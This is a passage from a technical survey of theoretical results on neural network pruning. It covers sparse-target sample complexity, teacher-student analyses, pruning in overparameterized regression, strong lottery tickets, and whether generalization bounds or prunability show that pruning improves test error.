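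A dense network that starts from rotationally symmetric random weights treats all directions in the input space alike, and rotating the inputs doesn't change how training proceeds. A rotation can turn a direction that involves ten inputs into one that involves all of them, so the network gains nothing from the original direction being sparse. It needs as many examples as it would for the hardest direction. Pruning breaks this symmetry by removing the weights of particular inputs.

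The number of examples needed depends on an exponent $k$, which is 1 if the label correlates with the weighted sum and 2 if it correlates only with its square. When $s$ is at most $\sqrt d$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the pruned network needs about $s^k$ examples, while methods that ignore the choice of coordinates need at least about $d^{k/2}$. With 10,000 inputs, ten of them relevant, and $k=2$, the pruned network needs about 100 examples and the other methods need at least about 10,000.

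The method prunes the network using the data, takes one large gradient step on the hidden layer, and then trains the output weights. To get the full advantage, the amount of pruning has to match the sparsity of the target. Vural and Erdogdu extend the result to several weighted sums at once, but only for a case with $k=2$.

Vural and Erdogdu acknowledge that the lower limit for dense networks does not directly apply to ordinary gradient descent. The limit covers algorithms that learn only from approximate averages of the label multiplied by some function of the input, and it allows the errors in those averages to be as unhelpful as possible. In ordinary gradient descent, the errors come from random sampling. They also acknowledge that converting accuracy into a number of examples is a heuristic step. Still, they give a specific reason why a dense network should do worse, which the theorems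 of Zhang and colleagues do not.

### A teacher with fewer neurons than the student

A target can also be simple because it needs few neurons. Acharyya, Chattoraj and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Mechanical Analysis of Neural Network Pruning*, study a student with $Z$ times as many hidden neurons as its teacher. The inputs are Gaussian, the number of inputs goes to infinity, and the labels contain no noise. Following earlier work in statistical physics, they assume that training divides the student's neurons into equal groups, each of which copies one teacher neuron. Under this assumption, the trained student has no error.

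Pruning this student without retraining can only increase its error, and exact formulas give the increase under these assumptions. The table applies these formulas to a teacher with five neurons and output weights of 1, and a student with 20 neurons. The error is half the mean squared difference between the student's and teacher's outputs. Removing all 20 student neurons would give an error of 0.833.

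| What remains | 25% kept | 10% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.502 | 0.691 |
| Diverse neurons | 0.469 | 0.688 |
| Random connections | 0.468 | 0.666 |
| Diverse neurons, with larger output weights | 0 | 0.500 |

A determinantal point process selects the "diverse" neurons. In this setting, it never picks two neurons from the same group until it has picked one from each. Random selection may keep two copies of one teacher neuron and none of another. Removing random connections leaves every neuron in place, so the student keeps partial information about the whole teacher.

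Acharyya and colleagues proved that random connection pruning does at least as well as diverse neuron pruning for $Z\ge4$ and keep rates up to $1/Z$, but only when the output weights are not enlarged to compensate for the pruned neurons. Enlarging them changes the ranking, because five neurons from different groups can then reproduce the teacher exactly, with each output weight making up for the three missing copies.

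The experiments on real images used corrected weights for all methods. Random connection pruning did better on CIFAR-10 at every keep rate tested, but on MNIST it did better only when more than 40 percent of the first layer's weights remained. Removing the smallest weights did best on both datasets.

This analysis helps compare pruning methods, but it can't show that pruning improves generalization, because the dense student's error is already zero. Showing a benefit would require a version in which the dense student still makes errors, for example because of noisy labels. The simulations did include noisy labels, but they too compared pruning methods with one another.

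### Training small, or training large and then pruning

Chang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Provable Benefits of Overparameterization in Model Compression*, ask whether it is better to train a small model from the start or to train a large one and prune it. They answer mainly for linear regression with Gaussian inputs, where they can calculate the test error exactly in the limit of many weights and examples.

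When the model has more weights than examples, gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest norm among those that fit the training data. Chang and colleagues prove that each weight in this solution behaves like a shrunken copy of the true weight plus Gaussian noise. After magnitude pruning, the test error converges to

$$\sigma^2+\mathbb{E}\Big[\Lambda\,\big(B-T_t(X)\big)^2\Big].$$

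Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise, $\Lambda$ is the variance of an input, $B$ is that input's true weight, and $X$ is its trained weight. The function $T_t$ sets values smaller than the cutoff $t$ to zero. The formula has the same form as the example with 1,000 numbers, except that the readings are also shrunk. The proof assumes uncorrelated inputs.

Suppose a model has three training examples for every ten weights, the labels have no noise, the inputs have equal variance, and 1 percent of the true weights are non-zero and equal. Each trained weight is then 30 percent of its true value, plus noise, and the dense model's test error is 70 percent of the label variance. Keeping only the largest 1 percent of the weights lowers the error to about 49 percent, because pruning removes most of the noise but doesn't undo the shrinkage of the kept weights. Retraining those weights should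 lower the error to less than 1 percent.

Chang and colleagues also study targets that are only roughly sparse, for which retraining can do harm. Suppose there are 100 uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, ten with a true weight of 5 and ninety with a true weight of 1, and 120 examples with no label noise.

| Model | Expected squared error on new data |
|---|---|
| All 100 inputs | 0 |
| All 100 inputs, then pruned to the ten largest weights | 90 |
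| The ten most important inputs only | 98 |

A model with ten inputs has an error of at least 90 because it leaves out the other ninety. If it trains without them, their effect on the labels acts as noise and makes its ten weights less accurate. The large model learns those ten weights exactly because it trains on all the inputs. Retraining after pruning would bring the noise back and raise the error from 90 to 98.

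Chang and colleagues found the same effect in models with more weights than examples. In one case, training on all the inputs and then pruning worked better than training on only the most informative inputs, even with perfect knowledge of which ones they were. Because the inputs had different variances, pruning by the squared weight times the variance of its input, as in Optimal Brain Damage, worked better than pruning by magnitude.

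Retraining helps when inputs are strongly correlated. If ten inputs are identical, the trained model spreads its prediction equally over them. Pruning seven leaves 30 percent of the prediction, and retraining lets the other three make up the difference. Chang and colleagues prove that with perfectly correlated inputs, the retrained model has the same expected error as the dense one.

They also trained ResNet-20 networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 and pruned them to about 28,000, 70,000 or 109,000 weights. After retraining, networks that started wide did better than small networks trained from scratch, although the pruned networks had been trained twice. Those with 109,000 weights were about as accurate as the dense networks they came from.

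*A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* (2021) explains that the improvement is relative to other models pruned to the same sparsity from dense models of different sizes. A pruned model can be the best small model and still have a much larger error than the dense one, as in the example with 100 inputs.

### A convergence rate for smooth targets

Kohler, Krzyżak and Molinero Römer assume a smooth target instead of a sparse one in *Learning of deep neural network regression estimates using gradient descent with pruning* (August 2026). Their network starts fully connected and uses the logistic activation function $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Before training, each neuron above the first hidden layer keeps its connections to $r$ randomly chosen neurons in the layer below and permanently loses the others. The output weights start at zero.

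The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The inputs are bounded, and very large labels are rare.
- The function to be learned has smoothness $u$, which roughly means that it has $u$ continuous derivatives. It may depend on all $d$ inputs.
- Each neuron keeps at least $4(u+d)^2$ connections, and the network has at least $\log_2(u+d)$ layers.

The expected squared distance between the network and the true function is then at most of order

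$$n^{-\frac{2u}{2u+d}},$$

apart from a power of $\log n$. For $u=2$ and one input, ten times as many examples reduce this limit by a factor of about 6. For ten inputs, they reduce it by a factor of only about 2. If the inputs lie close to a surface of lower dimension $d^*$, then $d^*$ replaces $d$ in the exponent.

Up to logarithmic factors, no method can achieve a better rate for all functions of this smoothness. The rate doesn't show that pruning improves generalization, because an unpruned method could achieve the same one. In the proof, pruning mainly keeps the network simple enough to bound the approximation, training and generalization errors together.

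The theorem also requires an extremely wide network, because the random hidden layers must contain close copies of all the small networks needed to approximate the target. Even for $u=2$, one input and two layers, the width must grow faster than $n^{1{,}162}$.

The simulations used 2,000 neurons per layer and eight connections per neuron. With 100 examples and the higher of two noise levels, the pruned network's median error was 0.0086, compared with 0.0136 for the best dense network and 0.0076 for a smoothing spline, a standard curve-fitting method. With 400 examples and the lower noise level, a dense network did better than the pruned one, at 0.0014 compared with 0.0018. The pruned and dense networks also differed in width, initial weights and training method, so these results do not isolate the effect of pruning. The target curve has a jump, so it does not meet the theorem's smoothness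 assumption.

### Good subnetworks in random networks

Another group of theorems involves no training. Malach and colleagues were the first to prove that a large enough random network already contains a good subnetwork, a claim known as the "strong lottery ticket hypothesis". For each weight of a target network, they find random weights that produce nearly the same value, and prune the rest. The random network has to be wider than the target by a polynomial factor. Guha and colleagues tried to extend this theorem to iterative pruning.

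Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, reduced this to a logarithmic factor by adding several random weights together. Finding a single random number within 0.001 of a given weight takes about 1,000 draws. But 20 draws have more than a million subsets, and one of them is likely to have a sum that close. Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata (2020), in *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need*, independently obtained a logarithmic result.

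Later work extended the theorems to convolutional and residual networks, and *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025) considers the attention layers used in transformers. The logarithmic factor depends on being able to remove single weights. Ferré, Giroire and colleagues (2026) proved in *Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning* that approximating even a single ReLU neuron to within $\varepsilon$ takes a width of order $1/\varepsilon$ when only whole neurons can be removed, compared with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ when single weights can be removed.

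None of these theorems shows that a pruned network will generalize. The theorem of Pensia and colleagues covers every target network of a given size at once, as long as its weights are not too large. If one such target classifies new images correctly and another has memorized random labels, the same random network contains a close copy of each, and the choice between them has to come from the training data.

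Choosing the mask can therefore overfit just as choosing weights can, and it can be just as computationally hard. Malach and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can always find the best subnetwork.

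## Whether a smaller bound shows that pruning helps

Experiments on pruning compare the measured errors of two networks. Most of the theorems bound the error of one network at a time, and these bounds can rank two networks in the wrong order. Suppose a theorem guarantees an error of at most 40 percent for a dense network and at most 25 percent for its pruned version, while the true errors are 8 and 10 percent. Both guarantees hold, but pruning has made the network worse. The bound fell because it became tighter, going from 32 points above the true error to 15.

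### What would prove an improvement

An exact formula for both errors would show whether pruning helps. Such formulas exist for the example with 1,000 noisy readings and for the linear models that Chang and colleagues studied, but not for ordinary deep networks.

It would also show that pruning helps if we could prove, for example, that the dense network's error is at least 12 percent and the pruned network's is at most 10. The usual bounds don't give a useful lower limit on the dense network's error. A bound on the gap between training and test error in both directions implies that test error is at least the training error minus the complexity term, but this difference is zero or less once the network fits its training data. A useful lower limit therefore needs assumptions about the data. Yang and colleagues prove one, but for the extremely pruned network. Combined with their upper bound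 for the dense network, it proves that extreme pruning does harm. Vural and Erdogdu's lower limit comes closer to proving a benefit, although it does not directly cover ordinary gradient descent.

A third way is to bound the difference between the two errors directly. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, split the generalization gap of a trained predictor $f$ by comparing it with a substitute $g$. If $f$ is the dense network, $g$ the pruned one, $R$ the test error and $\widehat R$ the training error, then

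$$R(f)-\widehat R(f)=\big[R(f)-R(g)\big]+\big[R(g)-\widehat R(g)\big]+\big[\widehat R(g)-\widehat R(f)\big].$$

If the dense network has 8 percent test error and 0 percent training error, and the pruned network has 10 percent and 1 percent, the equation becomes $8=-2+9+1$. The 9 is the pruned network's gap between test and training error, which a bound for sparse networks limits. The 1 is its training error, which we can measure. The $-2$ is the effect of pruning, the dense network's test error minus the pruned network's, and a bound on the pruned network's gap gives no information about it.

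Testing two particular networks, one dense and one pruned, on held-out images can show which is more accurate without any theory. Suppose that, out of 10,000 test images, the dense network correctly classifies 400 that the pruned one gets wrong, and the pruned one correctly classifies 200 that the dense one gets wrong. The dense network is then 2 percentage points more accurate, with a standard error of about 0.24 points. This comparison does not explain the difference or show that it would recur with another training set.

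### Bounds and sparse double descent

If a bound adds the training error to a term that falls as sparsity increases, it predicts that pruning helps wherever training accuracy holds up. The dip in test accuracy in sparse double descent contradicts this prediction, although the bound is still valid as an upper limit.

Nong and Ledent present their bound, which is of this kind, as capturing the benefit of sparsity for generalization. Among the evidence for that benefit, they cite experiments by Bartoldson and colleagues, but in those experiments most of the benefit remained when the removed filters were put back.

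To follow the double descent curve, a bound needs a term that rises as pruning brings the network close to the interpolation threshold. The size of the weights can behave this way. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, studied linear regression with Gaussian inputs. They proved that every linear model that fits $n$ training examples exactly, and whose weights have a norm of at most $B$, has an expected squared error of at most about

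$$\frac{B^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2}{n},$$

where $x$ is an input vector and $B$ is at least the norm of the true weights.

A small calculation shows how this differs from counting weights. Take 100 training examples with 200 independent inputs of variance 1, of which only ten affect the label. The signal has variance 1 and the label noise 0.5. Someone who knows which inputs matter removes the irrelevant ones in stages, and fits the model again each time, choosing the smallest weights if several solutions fit equally well. The averages are:

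| Inputs kept ($k$) | Training error | Test error | Norm-based bound | Counting term $\sqrt{k/n}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 1.51 | 2.01 | 1.41 |
| 150 | 0 | 1.85 | 2.53 | 1.22 |
| 110 | 0 | 6.15 | 7.11 | 1.05 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 1.01 | – | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.56 | – | 0.32 |

Although every removed input was useless, removing 90 of them quadruples the test error. With 110 inputs left, the model can barely fit the noise in 100 labels, and only with large weights. The squared norm rises from about 1.0 to 6.5, which raises the norm-based bound, while the counting term falls throughout. The norm-based bound does not cover the last two rows because those models no longer fit the training data exactly.

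For neural networks, the best candidates are probably bounds that depend on measured properties of the trained weights. One is a PAC-Bayes bound centred on the initial weights, because in He and colleagues' experiments the distance from those weights followed the curve, at least on MNIST. Lotfi and colleagues report that their compression bounds were tight enough to predict double descent.

### Robustness to pruning as a predictor

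A loose bound can still be a good predictor. If the bound for every network in a group were five times too high, the bounds would still rank the networks perfectly. Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested a measure of this kind. They remove a trained network's smallest weights in a single cut, without retraining, and find the smallest fraction of weights they can keep while the training loss stays no more than 10 percent above its original value. They call this fraction "prunability", so a low value means that the network tolerates heavy pruning.

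Their motivation is a PAC-Bayes bound for randomly pruned networks with noisy weights. If $p$ is the keep rate, $w$ the weights before pruning, and $c$ the number of keep rates tried, the average generalization gap is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tfrac{p}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2+\ln\frac n\delta+\ln c}{2(n-1)}}.$$

The bound shrinks as $p$ falls. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that it is vacuous for many large networks and treat it only as a reason to run the experiment.

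They trained 324 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, varying the width, depth, weight decay, data augmentation and dropout rate. (Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of a network during training.) They then used Kendall's rank correlation to compare the networks' ranking by each measure with their ranking by generalization gap. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings agree on every pair of networks, 0 if they agree on half, and −1 if they agree on none. The last column of the table averages the correlations found when only one training setting varies at a time.

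| Measure | All networks | One setting at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Margins at several layers, combined by regression | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Speed of training | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Prunability, magnitude pruning | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Prunability, random pruning | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Tolerance of random noise in the weights | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Number of weights left after pruning | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Number of weights before pruning | −0.09 | −0.10 |
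| Size of the weights (Frobenius norms) | −0.61 | −0.11 |

A correlation of 0.65 means prunability ordered about 82 percent of the pairs correctly. Prunability did better than noise tolerance, the closest measure of flatness, but worse than the margins and the speed of training. The number of weights left after pruning was almost useless for ranking these networks, which counts against using bounds based on that number to predict generalization.

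Prunability's success in predicting generalization came mostly from differences in dropout. When only the dropout rate varied, the correlation was 0.70, compared with 0.23 for depth, 0.16 for width, and about zero for weight decay and augmentation. Dropout trains a network to work with parts missing, so it probably makes the network easier to prune and reduces overfitting. Prunability could then predict generalization without causing it. In a further test of how much information prunability provides about the generalization gap once the training settings are known, it scored much lower than the margins (0.03 compared with 0.18). Kuhn and colleagues conclude that a direct causal link is somewhat less likely for prunability.

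They also trained networks of 32 widths on CIFAR-100, where test loss followed a double descent curve. Prunability correlated with test loss more strongly than the other measures did, at 0.36, but its correlation with test error was only 0.13.

These results concern which dense networks generalize well, not whether pruning improves them. Suppose network A can keep its training loss with 10 percent of its weights, while network B needs 40 percent. Before pruning, A has a test error of 6 percent and B has a test error of 9 percent. A is more prunable and generalizes better, so prunability ranks the two networks correctly even if pruning raises both test errors by half a percentage point.

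Networks that tolerate heavy pruning may even have less to gain from it. *Quantifying lottery tickets under label noise* (2023) found that the best pruned networks had similar test errors and sizes, whatever the size and accuracy of the dense networks they came from. If so, the least accurate dense networks gain the most from pruning, and according to Kuhn and colleagues, these networks also tend to tolerate pruning least.

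In one experiment, Kuhn and colleagues did compare networks before and after pruning. Pruning a ResNet18 without retraining sometimes lowered its test loss, whereas random changes of the same size to the same weights did not. A second network showed no such improvement. Test loss can also fall without the network making fewer mistakes. For example, lowering its confidence in a wrong answer from 99 to 80 percent reduces the loss, but the answer is still wrong. *Quantifying lottery tickets under label noise* reports that pruned networks were less prone to overconfidence, which may partly explain the lower loss.

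### Limits of uniform convergence

Bounds can also grow while test error falls as the training set gets larger. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained five-layer networks on $n$ MNIST images, for different values of $n$, updating the weights after every image. Test error fell in proportion to $n^{-0.43}$. The spectral-norm bound of Bartlett and colleagues and a similar PAC-Bayes bound grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$, because the norms in them grew with $n$. At these rates, 16 times as many images would cut the error to less than a third and make the bounds more than six times as large. The mismatch was smaller with larger batches.

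Nagarajan and Kolter trace the problem to uniform convergence, the technique behind most of these bounds. Uniform convergence bounds the gap between training and test error for every network in a class at once, as the union bound does in the counting argument. They built an example in which this technique cannot give a useful bound, even if the class contains only the classifiers that training produces.

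Each input has a few signal coordinates, which determine the label, and a very large number $D$ of noise coordinates. A linear classifier starts with all its weights at zero and takes one gradient step. With 10,000 noise coordinates per training example, its score for the correct class works out as follows:

- On a new example, the signal contributes 4 and the noise a random amount with a standard deviation of about 0.32. A mistake would take a deviation of 12.5 standard deviations, which has a probability of about $4\times10^{-36}$.
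- On a training example, the signal again contributes 4. The classifier has also memorized that example's noise, which adds about 32.
- If someone reverses the sign of the noise in a training example, the memorized part contributes −32. The score is then about −28, so the classifier is wrong.

The noise is symmetric, so reversing all its signs gives an equally likely data set. A uniform bound has to hold for nearly every data set paired with any of the trained classifiers, including pairs where the classifier has almost no test error but is wrong on every example in the data set. The gap between test and training error is then nearly 100 percent, so the bound must be at least that large.

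In this example, pruning improves the bound without noticeably improving the error. Setting the noise weights to zero leaves a classifier with very few weights and an informative bound, but the dense classifier was already wrong on only about one in $10^{35}$ examples. Nagarajan and Kolter point out that the pruned classifier's bound does not fully explain why the dense classifier generalizes, and that here no uniform bound can be extended to the dense classifier.

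They found the same kind of failure in a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons, trained to tell which of two spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.1, a point lies on. Its test error fell as the training set grew. But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network got all of them wrong. They suggest that deep networks learn a boundary that is simple overall but has tiny irregularities around the training examples. Compression may give smaller bounds by removing these irregularities, which hardly affect test error. If that is right, pruned networks could often have much smaller bounds than dense ones but about the same test error.

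Two replies defend uniform convergence in a modified form. Negrea and colleagues apply it to the substitute $g$ and deal with the other two terms of their formula separately. For linear regression, they choose $g$ to be the model that training would have produced from noiseless labels. This recovers good bounds for the original model, but requires a separate argument about how much the two models' errors differ.

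Koehler and colleagues apply uniform convergence only to models with zero training error. This avoids the problem of the reversed data set, since a classifier that gets every example in that set wrong does not have zero error on it. Their proof covers Gaussian linear regression, and they leave other data as an open problem. Nagarajan and Kolter's argument is also limited to bounds that restrict the gap in both directions. They show that their argument covers the usual PAC-Bayes bounds, although these are normally stated in one direction.

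Other results limit how tight a bound can be without information about the source of the data. *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (2020) proves that a common type of bound must sometimes be very loose for the linear model with the smallest weights that fits the data. Koehler and colleagues note that this result covers only bounds that don't use the training error. *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (2022) constructs data for which a margin bound can guarantee nothing better than a fixed constant on about half of all training sets. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves that, for overparameterized models, no bound computed only from the training set and the trained network can be uniformly tight. So a general proof that pruning helps would probably have to assume something about the data, as the theorems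 on sparse targets do.

### Tests of generalization measures in 2025 and 2026

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that many measures are fragile, because they change greatly when training changes in ways that hardly affect test error. They trained ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST and calculated the path norm, which combines the products of the weights along all routes from input to output. With small training sets, the path norm was about $10^5$ under ordinary gradient descent with momentum and about 0.1 under Adam at the same learning rate. Reducing Adam's learning rate to a tenth raised it to between $10^5$ and $10^6$. This sensitivity makes it hard to compare pruned and dense networks, because iterative pruning also restarts the learning rate and trains for longer.

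A standard PAC-Bayes measure was more stable, but it gave nearly the same values for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, even though the networks made far more errors on CIFAR-10. Several measures of this type also barely changed when labels were wrong, which is a serious weakness for explaining pruning because its benefit depends strongly on how many labels are wrong.

The best measure was a bound based on the probability that random weights produce a function that fits the training data. It tracked both the difficulty of the data and the share of wrong labels. But it does not depend on how the network was trained, so it could not reflect the effect of longer training, which Jin and colleagues found was behind the gains on clean data.

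Zhang and Louis also examined the compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues. As the number of examples grew, the complexity term stayed almost flat, while the compressed network's training error rose towards its test error. They conclude that the bounds are tight mainly because they include this large training error, and that they may reflect how well the network was compressed more than why the original network generalizes.

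A bound's correlation with test error can be misleading for a similar reason. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.79 between test error and a bound computed from the ImageNet training set alone, but training error alone had the same correlation. A fuller bound reached 0.99, but only when its added term was estimated from validation images. Because these images are held out from training, an estimate from them already measures something close to test error.

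Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* They start from a 2019 study in which Yiding Jiang and others compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 networks. Two measures that combined sharpness and weight size into one number reached rank correlations of only 0.36 and 0.40. Cheng and colleagues instead kept sharpness and complexity separate. They took pairs of networks in which one had both lower sharpness and lower complexity, and counted how often that network still had the larger generalization gap, which would happen half the time by chance.

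The error rate depended heavily on the choice of measures. For a ResNet18 without batch normalization, curvature at the minimum combined with the norm of the weights was wrong on 49.5 percent of the pairs. Measuring sharpness by changing each weight by a typical 50 percent of its size lowered the figure to 3.4 percent. Magnitude pruning also makes large relative changes, 100 percent for every removed weight, which may help explain why prunability predicted generalization better than tolerance of small noise did.

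When networks with different architectures were pooled, the norm of the weights was wrong on about 30 percent of the pairs, even with the better measure of sharpness. Measuring complexity by the size of the network's outputs reduced this to about 2 percent. But for a wide ResNet without batch normalization, even these measures were wrong on about 31 percent.

Cheng and colleagues compared networks that differed in training settings, architecture and data. They did not compare dense networks with their pruned versions, but their test would suit such pairs because it changes each weight in proportion to its size, which leaves the removed weights at zero.
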